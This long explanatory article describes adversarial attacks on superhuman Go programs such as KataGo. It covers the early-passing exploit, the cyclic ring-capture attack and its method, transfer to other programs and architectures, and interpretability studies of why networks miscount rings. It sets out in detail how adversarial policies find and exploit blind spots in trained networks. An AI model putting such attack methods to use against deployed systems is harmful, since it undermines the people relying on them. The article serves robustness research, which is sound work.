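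People had also found the passing trick before, without training a network. A former moderator on OGS recalled a cheat who had provoked a program into passing early and used the trick from several accounts, and another player claimed to have discovered it against the program Leela Zero more than a year before. Both accounts are brief recollections that omit the program's settings.

Another critic, a specialist in multi-agent systems, wrote on Twitter that textbooks already explain why simple self-play can leave a program exploitable. The researchers replied that most machine-learning experts they consulted beforehand had expected the attack to fail. The textbook result shows that an exploit may exist, but it does not show how much computing it takes to find one. This adversary needed 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

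### How much of the attack was simple

The adversary's strategy looks simple enough to write by hand, and Wang and colleagues tried to do so with four fixed attacks, each of which also passed whenever passing would win the game.

| Attack | How it chooses a move |
|---|---|
| Edge | A random legal move in the outermost ring of the board that still has room |
| Spiral | The same ring, filled in counterclockwise order |
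| Random | Any legal move at random |
| Mirror | The opponent's last move reflected across a diagonal of the board, or the nearest legal point |

The edge attack did best, winning 45 per cent of its games as White against the 2022 network without search. None of the four attacks worked well once the network used at least 4 visits. Their wins usually came from White's komi, so they almost never won as Black. The trained adversary won with both colours, often by more than 50 points. Checkpoint 127, which without search lost every game to random moves, also lost every game to the edge attack.

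One of the researchers, a novice, also tried to copy the adversary by hand after watching some of its games. This did not work against KataGo at the settings used in the paper, but the novice won by 18.5 points against a KataGo program on the KGS server that played without search and had the courtesy option turned on.

A crude version of the trick could therefore beat an older network, or one set to pass easily. Beating the 2022 network as both Black and White took additional skill, which the adversary had learned in training.

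### The repair and its side effect

Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when passing could not hurt it. After KataGo's search, the new rule sets the probability of passing to zero unless KataGo has no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory.

A region is pass-alive territory for a player if all of that player's groups around it are pass-alive and at most one point inside it does not touch them. The opponent cannot make two eyes there, so any stones they place inside can never become safe. The rule also stops KataGo from playing in its own pass-alive territory. Otherwise, when KataGo is barred from passing as it prefers, it might fill its own liberties and eventually lose the area.

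The repair weakened KataGo only slightly. The repaired network won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits, a gap of about 30 Elo points. But the repair also made KataGo keep playing long after a game was decided, which frustrates human opponents.

The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired network and all 1,600 in a separate test. Since the repair changed almost nothing except when KataGo could pass, early passing must have caused KataGo's earlier losses. The hand-written attacks also failed, although the mirror attack won very occasionally.

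But the repair created a new weakness. In a seki, opposing groups share their last few liberties, and whoever plays on one of them first lets the other side capture. Both players should therefore leave the area alone and pass once the rest of the board is settled, but the repaired network often could not pass.

In one example, Black leads and only a seki in the corner is unresolved. The original network, playing Black with 128 visits, passes and wins by 8.5 points. The repaired network has to move, so it plays into the seki and loses its stones there, and White wins by 25.5 points.

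Wang and colleagues discovered this by training another adversary against the repaired network, starting from the weights of an early KataGo network instead of random ones. The adversary learned to set up such positions repeatedly, but it lost to the original network, which could pass.

### The same search, repeated

According to FAR AI, the team also built the repair to keep new adversaries from getting stuck on the passing exploit. Once an adversary has found an easy way to win, training does little to push it toward another. With the repair in place, the same kind of search found the attack on ring-shaped groups.

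Because the repair had caused the seki problem, the team had to check that the new adversary's success was not another side effect. An early version of the adversary won all 500 games against the original 2022 network playing without search, and 77.6 per cent of 500 games when that network used 2,048 visits. The passing exploit had failed at far fewer visits.

On 30 November 2022, less than a month after the first reports, a note in the OGS thread announced a new version of the paper with much better attacks. The title later changed from "Professional-Level" to "Superhuman" Go AIs. One draft under the new title gave a win rate above 77 per cent against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023 gave more than 97 per cent. The new adversary captured KataGo's stones during play, so it did not depend on how the game was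 scored. A commenter on LessWrong who looked at the first of the new games thought it answered the complaint about technicalities, because KataGo had made a very serious blunder.

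## The cyclic attack, move by move

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, analysed one of the new adversary's wins in detail. *Game analysis*, a page on FAR AI's project website, gives the full record and lists Pelrine at 6 dan, a high expert rank. The victim was the 2022 network with the rule against early passing, playing Black with 1,600 visits a move. The adversary played White with 600 visits. This version of the adversary had trained for 498 million of its eventual 545 million steps and had not yet practised against any victim that used more than 256 visits.

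### One game from start to finish

White's opening moves were poor. By move 9 the victim's value head estimated Black's chance of winning at above 90 per cent, and Pelrine thought a human playing Black in a high-level match would also have had a large advantage from that position.

At move 20 White began to build a small group in one quarter of the board that any strong player would call dead. Go players call the shape a square four because the group encloses only a two-by-two block of points. White would need two moves in a row inside the block to make two eyes, and Black can always answer the first. Black can therefore leave the group alone and treat the area as Black's own, but only while the black stones around it are safe. If White captures those stones, the white group comes back to life. The adversary used this tactic consistently.

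White placed most of its other stones on the second and third lines from the edge, and Black took the centre. This was also typical, and the team suspected that it helped the adversary later, because a victim already strong in the centre will leave some moves there unanswered.

From move 74, White put its dead stones to use, slowly surrounding Black's stones in the top left over more than 100 moves. Meanwhile, those black stones joined into a ring that was not connected to Black's other groups. Black still had straightforward moves that would have saved the ring and won the game by a huge margin. Pelrine judged that any human of the victim's usual strength would have found them easily, and that someone who had played for only a few months might have found them too.

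Move 189 was Black's last chance to save the ring, but the move it played did not save it. The game went on for another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

Capturing a large ring changes the score by far more than the number of stones in it. If White captures 60 black stones, Black loses 60 points and White can gain the same number as territory, so the margin moves by about 120. White's inside group also survives. This is why the adversary can give up most of the board and still win easily. *Cyclic attack*, another page on the project website, lists sample games by the fully trained adversary. The adversary won six games against the 2022 network without search, by between 106.5 and 137.5 points. In ten games against the same network with 4,096 visits, it won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost two, by 155.5 and 231.5 points. Wang and colleagues think the margins are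 so large because the adversary either captures a large group or gives up almost everything in a failed attempt.

### The method in general

Wang and colleagues describe the method in three steps:

1. Set up an inside group, and let or lure the victim into surrounding it, which creates the ring.
2. Surround the ring from outside.
3. Make the capture certain before the victim starts to defend.

Throughout, the attacker must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. Pelrine, who later learned to play the attack himself, once captured a ring but lost because the program had enough points elsewhere, according to *Human games* on the project website.

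The first step works because the victim responds with moves that are usually good. Surrounding a dead group secures its area, and the surrounding stones end up linked in a loop. The inside group does not have to survive. The original cyclic adversary sometimes let the victim capture it and then played new stones into the empty space. *Vision transformer*, also on the project website, describes a later adversary that lost its inside group at move 255 and set up another. By move 283, the victim could no longer save its loop.

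In the second step, the attacker has to stop the ring from connecting to a living group, making two eyes, or capturing some of the stones around it, any of which would save it. White's encircling stones are often weak themselves, so the fight usually becomes a race to fill the other side's liberties.

A simplified example shows that the third step can succeed or fail by a single move. Suppose the black ring and the weakest white group around it have seven liberties each, neither has eyes, they share no liberties, and it is Black's turn. If Black starts filling White's liberties now, Black captures on the seventh move, when White has made only six. If Black plays elsewhere once, White fills one of the ring's liberties, leaving it with six against White's seven, and White wins the race by one move. Black has lost the game at that point, even though the ring still has six liberties and nothing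 on the board is in atari.

Wang and colleagues measure the depth of such a trap by its moves-to-capture, the number of moves between the victim's last chance to win and the capture of the ring. The larger the number, the further ahead the victim has to look to see the danger.

The researchers tested the adversary on boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19 against the 2022 network with 8,192 visits. It formed rings and won games only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger. A likely reason is that the structure takes up too much of a smaller board. By a rough count, a square four with its own walls fills a block of 4 by 4 points. A ring around it makes the block 6 by 6, and a full encirclement makes it 8 by 8, or 64 points. That is nearly 80 per cent of a 9 by 9 board but only 44 per cent of a 12 by 12 board. The attacker can save some stones by using the edge, but a small board still leaves little room for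 the rest of the game.

### Results against the 2022 network

The fully trained adversary used 600 visits a move in all of these matches.

| Victim's visits per move | Rule against early passing | Games | Adversary's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | Yes | 1,048 | 1,048 | 100% |
| 1 (no search) | No | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 1,007 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 973 | 97.3% |

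The finished adversary's matches without the passing rule confirm that the repair did not cause this weakness. At 4,096 visits, the original network lost slightly more often than the repaired one, though the 1.6-point gap is about the largest that chance alone would be likely to produce. The researchers also checked that none of the adversary's wins came from the old passing trick.

At 4,096 visits, the victim examines almost seven times as many positions per move as the adversary. The adversary's win rate falls when the victim searches much more than this, but stays above 50% even at 10 million visits.

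### The games it lost

Pelrine studied ten games that the adversary lost to the 2022 network at 1,600 visits. In every one, the adversary had built either a ring or a ring with one stone missing, and the network probably misjudges both in the same way. So the adversary completed the first step each time and failed later.

In four of the games the adversary missed a capture, sometimes because A-MCTS-S predicted the victim's moves as if the victim did not search. A-MCTS-R chose the right move in those cases. Pelrine's other possible causes were that the adversary's network sometimes misjudges rings and that its general skill at Go is too low.

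In the other six games the adversary never had a clear chance to capture. The victim broke out of the encirclement, either by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the ring to another of its groups. These escapes are weak evidence that the victim's search had found the threat, because, as Pelrine noted, a program would typically play the same moves to finish off a game it was winning easily.

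Wang and colleagues tested the forecasting problem further in 50 games against a victim with 1 million visits. The adversary lost nine, but in five of those it had trapped the ring and reached a winning position before letting the victim escape. The researchers returned to the last winning position in each of the five games and had the adversary choose again, this time simulating the victim's search. It found the right move in two of the positions with 10 simulated visits, three with 100, four with 10,000 and all five with 100,000. The adversary's win rate therefore understates how often the victim made an exploitable error.

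### How badly it plays otherwise

Tony Wang, one of the paper's lead authors, was the novice who beat both adversaries. The passing adversary lost to him by 314.5 and 253.5 points, and the cyclic adversary lost by far less. The cyclic adversary's smaller losses suggest that it had learned some ordinary Go, which it would need to surround a large group.

The adversary's month on KGS, where it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, also provided an independent check on the non-transitivity. Other programs on the server lost to its cyclic attack, while human novices beat it. A person whose ring is in danger usually notices that it is short of liberties and saves it. The adversary then has no other way to win, because it has given up most of the board.

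### Against other Go programs

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but Wang and colleagues also tested it, without further training, against two other open-source programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. They ran Leela Zero's final network with up to 40,000 visits a move and ELF OpenGo's with 80,000, settings at which both programs won most of their games against KataGo's 2022 network with 128 visits. The adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, so its predictions were often wrong.

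The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent). With so few games, the true win rates could be from about 3 to 12 per cent against Leela Zero and from about 1 to 8 per cent against ELF OpenGo. The sample games on the project website's *Transfer* page include two wins over Leela Zero, by 354.5 and 367.5 points. With a komi of 6.5, those are the largest possible margins on a 19×19 board for Black and White respectively, so the adversary must have ended up owning every point.

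These win rates are low, but an ordinary novice with the adversary's KGS rank would have no realistic chance of winning a single game. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, point out that even the best human players would struggle to win 1 per cent of games against such programs. On the Elo scale, a player who wins 3.5 per cent of games against ELF OpenGo should rate about 575 points below it, at about 3,820. The best human of 2022 rated 3,845 on the same scale.

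The adversary did much worse against these programs than against KataGo, but tests by David Wu suggest this isn't because they judge rings better. In the comments on *Go has been un-solved*, a LessWrong post about the attack, he reported that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, all misjudged rings as badly as KataGo did on particular positions he tested by hand. He thought an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would probably beat them consistently too.

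According to an experienced Go player in the LessWrong discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, strong programs share the error but differ in which of several almost equally good moves they prefer. The adversary is losing for most of the game, and it depends on the victim not happening to play a move that spoils its plan. Suppose one plan can be spoiled by two moves that any opponent might play by chance, and another by ten moves that KataGo almost never plays. Training against KataGo favors the second plan, but a program with different habits may play one of the ten moves without recognizing the threat.

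The same commenter noticed that the adversary often blundered after reaching a winning position, and would lose its advantage several times before finally winning. KataGo rarely exploited these blunders, so the adversary never learned in training that they were mistakes. Each one would give another opponent a chance to escape.

The researchers were not sure whether better forecasts would have helped. One of them explained on LessWrong that modelling the other programs properly would have taken a lot of extra software work.

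Tseng and colleagues later built a Go program on a vision transformer, a type of neural network quite different from the convolutional networks in KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The original cyclic adversary, with no further training, won 2.5 per cent of its games against this program at 512 visits.

These results matter for an attacker who cannot query the target. Gleave and colleagues conclude that access to a sufficiently similar system can be enough, but it gave this adversary only a few wins per hundred games. The error carried over to other programs much better than the adversary's method of exploiting it.

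### How the attack developed during training

The adversary learned to make rings only later in training. To see how its play changed, the team took versions from roughly every tenth of the training run and sampled about 200 games, five by each version against each of four victims. Three victims played without search: the small early network that opened the curriculum, checkpoint 127, and the 2022 network. The fourth was the 2022 network with 4,096 visits. All four had the rule against early passing. Whenever the adversary won, it did so through one key capture that the victim had misjudged. No victim lost simply by playing too cautiously.

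At first, the adversary quickly learned to beat the small network but improved only slowly against the others. Pelrine found no consistent plan in these games. The victims seemed to have trouble counting liberties in many kinds of position, and the adversary captured whatever stones it could.

By about 220 million steps, the adversary was consistently beating checkpoint 127 and the 2022 network without search. It lured the victim into forming one very large group with few liberties, then surrounded the group with kos and with single stones that it left in atari. The group was sometimes a ring but more often not. The victim's own move often allowed the capture. For example, when a large black group has two liberties left and White threatens to cut off part of it, Black fills one of the liberties to keep everything connected. This leaves the whole group with one liberty, and White captures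 it all. In one game the team examined, Black should have given up a few stones at the bottom to secure the rest. Instead, Black played a move that left its entire right side open to capture on the next turn. White didn't capture it at once, and the players exchanged a few moves on the left, but Black missed these further chances to escape.

This early method worked only against victims that did not search. The victim could usually still save the group, or the important part of it, until just before the capture, so even a moderate search was deep enough to find the threat. The adversary's win rate against the 2022 network with 4,096 visits stayed close to zero.

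At the same time the adversary began to lose more often to the small early network, by far the weakest of the four victims. The team suspected that this network was no better at recognising the trap, but played many more defensive moves when it was far ahead, even where other moves would have gained more points. The stones that the adversary left in atari also helped the network, because capturing one of them often happened to save the large group. The team compared this with human beginners, who defend at random because they can't tell when a defence is necessary. The habit loses points in ordinary play, but here it protected the network, though the adversary still won some games.

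From about 270 million steps the adversary mostly attacked rings. It did very well against both stronger networks when they played without search, but until nearly 500 million steps it struggled against victims that used search. The team thinks its traps were too shallow. A successful attack on the 2022 network with 4,096 visits seemed to need a moves-to-capture of at least three, and many of the adversary's traps were below that. The kos and stones in atari that had helped the earlier method often made the traps shallower. Near the end of training the adversary learned to build rings with a higher moves-to-capture and began to win consistently against victims with more search.

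In the same LessWrong discussion, Adam Gleave recalled that after the team blocked the passing exploit, it doubted that the method could beat the repaired KataGo and considered cancelling the run. Stopping then would have made the repaired network look robust. The researchers let the run continue because they had idle graphics processors, and a few days later the adversary's win rate rose sharply.

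## Why the programs misjudge cyclic groups

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, gave the first detailed explanation of the error. He thinks KataGo's network learned a way of counting liberties that works on almost every group in Go but fails on a large ring. He thinks this happened because the network's design makes the faulty method easy to learn and because large rings are too rare in the training games to correct it. Later experiments count against the first reason but not the second.

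### Counting liberties around a loop

Wu set out the idea in comments on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved*, later retitled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional. Each layer recomputes the values at every point from the three-by-three block of points around it, so information moves only one point per layer. The network also computes some whole-board averages, but these don't show which stones belong to which group. To count a long group's liberties, the network has to pass partial counts from stone to stone over dozens of steps.

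The following rule for such a count is an invented example, and nobody has found it in KataGo's weights. Each stone sends a number to every stone connected to it. The number is the sender's own liberty count plus the numbers it has received from its other neighbours, so no stone gets its own contribution straight back. In the example, each liberty touches only one stone of the group.

The rule counts liberties exactly on a branching group. For example, a central stone with no liberties might be joined to three stones that have 2, 1 and 1. The centre receives 2, 1 and 1, which makes 4. The stone with 2 liberties receives 1 + 1 = 2 from the centre, adds its own 2, and also gets 4. The numbers then stop changing because every path through the group ends at a tip.

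A ring has no ends, so a liberty count passed from stone to stone can keep circling it. If the ring has 5 liberties, a count passed clockwise from one of its stones reaches 5 after one lap. Each stone then adds its liberties again, so the count is 10 after two laps and 15 after three.

The error matters most in a race. If the weakest white group around this black ring also has 5 liberties and it is Black's turn, Black wins by one move, but only by starting at once. With a count of 10, Black appears to have five moves to spare, but playing elsewhere loses the ring. KataGo's 2022 network is deep enough for this miscount to occur. A ring around a four-by-four area has 20 stones, and the network's 40 blocks, with two convolutions each, allow about 80 steps, or four laps.

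A correct count needs a record of which points it has already included. A commenter in the same discussion compared two definitions that a neural network might learn. One is the number of distinct empty points next to the group, which is right for every shape. The other is a running sum along the stones, with a correction for empty points that touch the group on several sides. The running sum takes less memory, and programmers often make the same mistake when they write code to explore a network of connections and forget to mark the places they have visited.

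Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games. In professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. The simple method would therefore be right in more than 99.9 per cent of games, so training would devote little of the network's capacity to a better one. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and the training games contain many of them.

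Wu's main evidence came from editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the loop but kept the inside group surrounded, the misjudgement went away. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties lay mostly outside it or in the space it shared with the inside group. The post's author doubted that the theory fully explained the errors, since KataGo solves simpler problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu answered that this supported his theory, because KataGo handles such problems when there is no large loop and consistently fails when there is one.

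The edits are good evidence that the loop triggers the error, but they don't show that the network is counting liberties twice. Wu's confidence of more than 70 per cent applied only to the general explanation that a convolutional network had too little data. He later suggested that the network may also miscount eyes in the same way. That error would be more serious, because a group with two eyes is safe whatever surrounds it, whereas extra liberties only help in a race.

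The evidence from KataGo fits a miscount of eyes better than a miscount of liberties. Its input already marks every group that has one, two or three liberties, so the network doesn't have to count them near the end of a race. Yet Wang and colleagues found that KataGo often kept predicting a win with high confidence until one move before the capture. A miscount of liberties should stop misleading the network once the input shows that only two are left, but a miscount of eyes could persist, since a living group can have exactly two liberties, one in each eye.

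The post presented the flaw as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that any capable learner will arrive at the same basic concepts. Liberties are about as basic as a concept in Go can be, and KataGo seemed to have learned something close to them but not the same. The comparison of the two definitions was a reply to this argument. Both definitions are simple, they hardly ever differ in ordinary games, and a small difference in how easy they are to compute could decide which one a network learns.

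### Looking inside the network

Wang and colleagues tried to find where in the network the misjudgement arises. They ran the network without search on pairs of boards that differ by one or two stones. In each pair except the control, the change makes or breaks a loop but leaves the game practically the same.

| Source of the position | Change between the two boards | Group in question |
|---|---|---|
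| Built by hand, with few moves left | Two adjacent stones swap colours | Dead on both boards |
| Game between a team member and KataGo | One stone changes colour | Dead on both boards |
| Based on one of the adversary's games | One stone moves by one point | Alive on both boards |
| Control, from the same game | The last stone played moves | Loop already broken on both boards |

In the first three pairs, the groups' status, their liberties and the best next moves stay the same, and the score changes by at most one point. A Go player would treat the two boards in each pair alike, but many versions of KataGo evaluated them very differently.

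The researchers then compared activations, the values that each layer computes for a given board, across nine versions of the network, with the 2022 network in the middle. The two newest had trained on some cyclic positions, which KataGo's developers added after learning of the attack. On the position from the team member's game, the versions differed little up to about layer 11 of roughly 40. The newest version then began to differ from the 2022 network, clearly by layer 16 and most strongly from layers 21 and 22. When the researchers averaged each channel over the whole board, the two newest versions diverged from the rest at about layer 21, while the others stayed close together.

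The pattern was clearest in layer 26, where two or three of the 256 channels differed between the 2022 network and the newest version at almost every point of the board. The same channels stood out when the researchers ran only the 2022 network and compared the board with a loop to the one without. They also stood out for the hand-built pair and, more faintly, for the living ring. They showed nothing unusual in the control pair, where neither board had a loop.

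The channels at layer 26 change along with the misjudgement, but this doesn't show that they cause it. The networks already differ several layers earlier, and Wang and colleagues note that these channels may not be the root of the problem. A simpler reading is that the channels carry the 2022 network's overall evaluation, which differs between the two boards of a pair. A count of liberties should show up mainly on the stones of the ring, but these channels changed across the whole board, which looks more like a summary of who is winning. The channels also responded to the living ring, which is some evidence against this reading, but that is one pair of positions.

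Researchers could test this by running the network on the board with the loop, replacing the values in those channels with the values from the board with the broken loop, and letting the remaining layers finish the computation. If the estimate of who is winning then became correct, those channels would be part of what causes the error. Repeating the replacement at earlier layers could show where the error begins. Wang and colleagues proposed layer 26 as a place for targeted interventions but did not carry any out.

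Nobody seems to have published such a test since, as of 2026. The nearest work is *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), which examined how Leela Zero's network reads ladders. Haoxing Du, who had studied that network, said in the LessWrong discussion that a group in a programme at the research organisation Redwood had looked into a problem related to liberty counting but had not got very far. She thought it was probably not hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works.

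### Replacing the architecture

If the relay of partial counts causes the error, a network that doesn't need a relay might avoid it. All the Go programs known to misjudge rings appeared to be convolutional, including FineArt and Golaxy, two strong Chinese programs whose code is not public. But they had also all learned by playing themselves, in the style of AlphaZero, so their shared weakness could have come from either the architecture or the training. Wu said at the time that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

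Tseng and colleagues tested this with their vision transformer program. It divides a full board, with a margin added, into 100 patches of two by two points. In each layer, every patch can draw information directly from every other, however far away. The researchers kept KataGo's input, output heads and search, and trained the network on games it played against itself. They used no games from convolutional networks, which might have passed on the error.

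The training went through networks of 4, 8 and 16 layers and used 1,247 GPU-days, though it would have taken an estimated 563 with efficient settings. The final network is weaker than KataGo at the same number of visits, but its estimated rating was 3,863 at 32,768 visits, just below the highest that any human had reached (3,877), and 3,974 at 65,536 visits. A version using 65,536 visits reached ninth place on KGS and won two of three games against professionals.

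This program also lost to cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues took the original cyclic adversary, which had won 2.5 per cent of its games at 512 visits, and trained it against the new program for another 409 GPU-days. It then won 78 per cent of its games at 65,536 visits, still by capturing rings, although it tended to make smaller inside groups on more crowded boards.

The adversary's training, including its earlier training against KataGo, took more than four times as much computation as the transformer's, so its wins are weak evidence that an attacker could easily beat such a program. They do show that the program misjudges rings. It also misjudged one in a test without an adversary, on an 11 by 11 board where Black is winning. With 512 visits, the program gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning on average. After the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, it gave White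 1.7 per cent. With 2,048 visits, it evaluated the position correctly even with the ring intact.

The fine-tuned adversary still beat the program on boards as small as 13 by 13, about the same limit as for the original attack on KataGo. If the program lost because sixteen layers were too few to work out what is happening across a full board, even with direct links between distant patches, it should have done much better on small boards. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem.

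As a control, they also trained a small convolutional network from scratch through self-play with the same settings. It lost heavily to the adversary they had fine-tuned against the transformer, so that attack was not specific to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable early in training, and as training continued they played better but lost more often to the adversaries. The convolutional network reached a given level of vulnerability at a lower playing strength, so the transformer may be slightly more robust.

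In the LessWrong discussion of *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's account of these experiments, the result led the commenter gwern to withdraw an earlier suggestion that convolutions might be inherently vulnerable. Gwern noted, however, that the attack on the transformer looked different. Wu replied that it matters little which variant an adversary happens to settle on, because there are so many kinds of cyclic fight.

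The error therefore does not require a convolutional network. A transformer can also double-count liberties, since it can learn to add them up along connected stones, and a running sum takes less memory there too.

### A hybrid network that does better

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported more encouraging results in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* with ResTNet, a network that mixes convolutional blocks, which are good at local patterns, with transformer blocks, which link distant points. The transformer blocks treat each point of the board separately instead of grouping points into patches. In tests on a 9 by 9 board, a pure transformer played much worse than a pure convolutional network, and the best mixture beat both.

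For the full board, they trained two 10-block networks on a million games by strong human players, one purely convolutional and the other with three transformer blocks. They tested both on 24 games from Wang's project website in which the original cyclic adversary had played KataGo, each with a ring on the board.

| Test | Convolutional network | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting who ends up owning the ring | 2.58 | 1.07 |
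| Games lost to the adversary from these positions | 70.44% | 23.91% |

The error is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the true owner, on a scale where Black is 1 and White is −1. A confident wrong prediction scores 4, and a prediction of 0, which means complete uncertainty, scores 1. The convolutional network did much worse than it would have by always predicting 0, and ResTNet did about as well as it would have by doing so. ResTNet's average near 1 could also come from confident predictions that are right for three quarters of the stones and wrong for the rest, which would match its share of lost games.

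Ju and colleagues played 30 games from each of the 24 positions, 720 in all. The drop in losses is far too large to be due to chance. But the adversary had trained only against KataGo and had no chance to adapt to ResTNet. In the experiment with the vision transformer, adaptation raised the adversary's win rate from a few per cent at 512 visits to 78 per cent at many more visits. Without a similar attack on ResTNet, its lower loss rate may mean only that this adversary is unfamiliar with it. ResTNet still lost nearly a quarter of the games to the adversary, which human novices can beat.

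Ju and colleagues also looked at which points the transformer blocks link together. In one position, they found a map of these links that highlighted exactly the white stones that survive to the end of the game, even though those stones were scattered across the board. This is suggestive, but each network computes many such maps, and they chose this one as an example.

### Too few rings in the training games

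After convolution was ruled out as a necessary cause, Tseng and colleagues named self-play as the likely remaining candidate. A program that plays only itself always faces an opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way, which may discourage exploration. FAR AI's version of *Beyond the Board* adds that the strategic dynamics of Go itself may be partly responsible.

Self-play could keep the error from being corrected. Suppose a ring forms by chance in one of KataGo's training games, and the network wrongly evaluates it as safe. The opponent uses the same network, so its search finds little value in surrounding the ring. The ring survives, its owner wins, and the value head trains on a result consistent with the mistake. The adversary in victim-play avoids this problem because its own network learns from the results of its attacks.

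Rarity could also explain the errors without any such loop of confirmation, as Wu stressed after the transformer result. Cyclic fights differ in the size of the ring, whether it has a large eye, a small one or none, whether the inside group is alive, and how many liberties each group has. Ordinary races for liberties vary just as much, and self-play explores them reasonably well. In Wu's view, too little of what the network learns from these races carries over to rings, and there are too few rings to learn from directly.

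Ju's experiment favours rarity over self-play itself as the explanation. The convolutional network it tested learned from human games and never played itself, yet it lost 70 per cent of its games from positions with rings. Human players don't share KataGo's blind spot, so their games should not reinforce the mistake, but those games contain hardly any large rings in danger. This is not strong evidence, because the network was small and much weaker than KataGo, and the researchers did not run the same positions with the rings broken. A weak network might have lost many of those too.

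There is a similar hint in one of the transformer's games against professionals, which it lost after its opponent played the flying dagger. Tseng's team had no access to the positions that KataGo's developers had added to counter that opening, and self-play alone had left the same weakness in a different kind of network.

After KataGo's developers began starting a few tenths of a per cent of its training games from cyclic positions, Wu saw the network's predictions on many of these positions change dramatically within two months. Later adversaries still found cyclic groups it misjudged. Because such a small share of games made such a difference, he inferred that dangerous cyclic groups had appeared in a much smaller share of its earlier training.

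A program could check his estimate by counting the large rings in the project's published self-play games and recording how often one was in danger, how often the opponent attacked it, and who won. If dangerous rings almost never appear, their rarity is enough to explain the misjudgment. If they appear regularly and opponents fail to exploit them, self-play is reinforcing the network's mistake. Wu's upper limit of 0.1 per cent would allow about 57,000 such games among the 57 million used to train the 2022 network, so the count would be informative.

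A controlled experiment would take more resources. Researchers could train several copies of a network from scratch with identical settings, add a different share of cyclic positions to each, and test them all on kinds of ring absent from their training. To test the effect of self-play, they could train another copy against varied opponents, with no hand-picked positions, and see whether rings begin to appear and get captured. Tseng and colleagues recommend methods of this type as a defence but have not tried them on Go.

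These causes could act together. One commenter on LessWrong imagined an adversary attacking a network that cannot represent rings in general. The network learns to avoid rings in one corner, so the adversary moves to the next. By the time the adversary returns to the first corner, the network has forgotten what it learned there. In that case, training against more varied opponents would not fix the problem without a better architecture.

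KataGo has now changed architecture. According to its training site, the first official release to support transformers came out in July 2026, and the first transformer networks joined the main training run that August. Nobody seems to have published a test of these networks on cyclic positions. Such a test would show whether the current program still makes the error. If the error were gone, the test would not show that the new architecture had fixed it, because KataGo's training has included cyclic positions since December 2022.

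## Whether confidence or deeper search reveals the error

If KataGo's output showed when it was in trouble, nobody would need an adversary to find its blind spot. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at every move, so a falling estimate might warn of an error. It can also search a position again with many more visits, and a different choice of move might expose the mistake.

### The victim's estimates

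In a typical loss to the original cyclic adversary, the 2022 network estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring. By then the network usually could not save the ring, because its last chance had come several moves earlier.

A forecast of 99 per cent is well calibrated if the player wins 99 of every 100 such games. With 4,096 visits, the 2022 network won fewer than 3 in 100 against this adversary. Wang and colleagues measured the error with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual result. A forecast that gave the eventual winner a 99 per cent chance scores 0.01, while 50 per cent scores 0.69 and 1 per cent scores 4.6. In the games the adversary won, the network's loss was higher than in self-play for most of the game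 and approached the self-play level only 40 to 50 moves from the end, probably because play often continues long after the capture.

Nobody can compute this loss during a game, because it depends on the result. A user watching live would see only the estimates, which swung wildly in some games before settling on defeat. In one randomly selected game, they changed suddenly between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight. Swings like these might serve as a warning, but Wang and colleagues do not report how often they happen in ordinary games, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

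The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly than KataGo's and were less confident. The adversary's network had trained on games against this victim, so its forecasts accounted for mistakes the victim had yet to make, whereas KataGo's network had trained only on self-play. The adversary's network would therefore probably give a better warning, but a user would have to train an adversary to get it, which already means finding the exploit.

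### Matches against a victim that searches more

A few visits were enough to stop the passing exploit. In the ring exploit, the search has to reach positions close to the capture before the network's estimates stop misleading it. Wang and colleagues tested how much search this takes by giving the victim up to 10 million visits a move, while the adversary kept its usual 600.

| Victim's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | 95 per cent confidence interval |
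|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain the fall from 97 to 82 per cent, but it could easily explain the fall from 82 to 72, so these matches do not show that the last tenfold increase in search helped.

A search of 10 million visits is over 100 times as large as the searches ELF OpenGo used to beat four leading professionals, and it takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. At that speed, the victim's moves in a 350-move game would take more than a week. To finish the games in a reasonable time, the researchers split the search across 10 parallel threads at 1 million visits and 1,024 at 10 million. This tends to weaken a search slightly, so a single-threaded search of the same size might have done a little better.

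When the victim lost at 10 million visits, it still lost by a wide margin. FAR AI published eight of these games, and the adversary won six of them by 89.5 to 167.5 points.

### Why the win rates are hard to interpret

A falling win rate does not by itself show that a victim with more search judges rings better. Wang and colleagues list three other possible causes:

- The predictions of A-MCTS-S get worse as the victim searches more.
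- The adversary had trained against victims with at most 131,072 visits, so a victim with far more search is an unfamiliar opponent.
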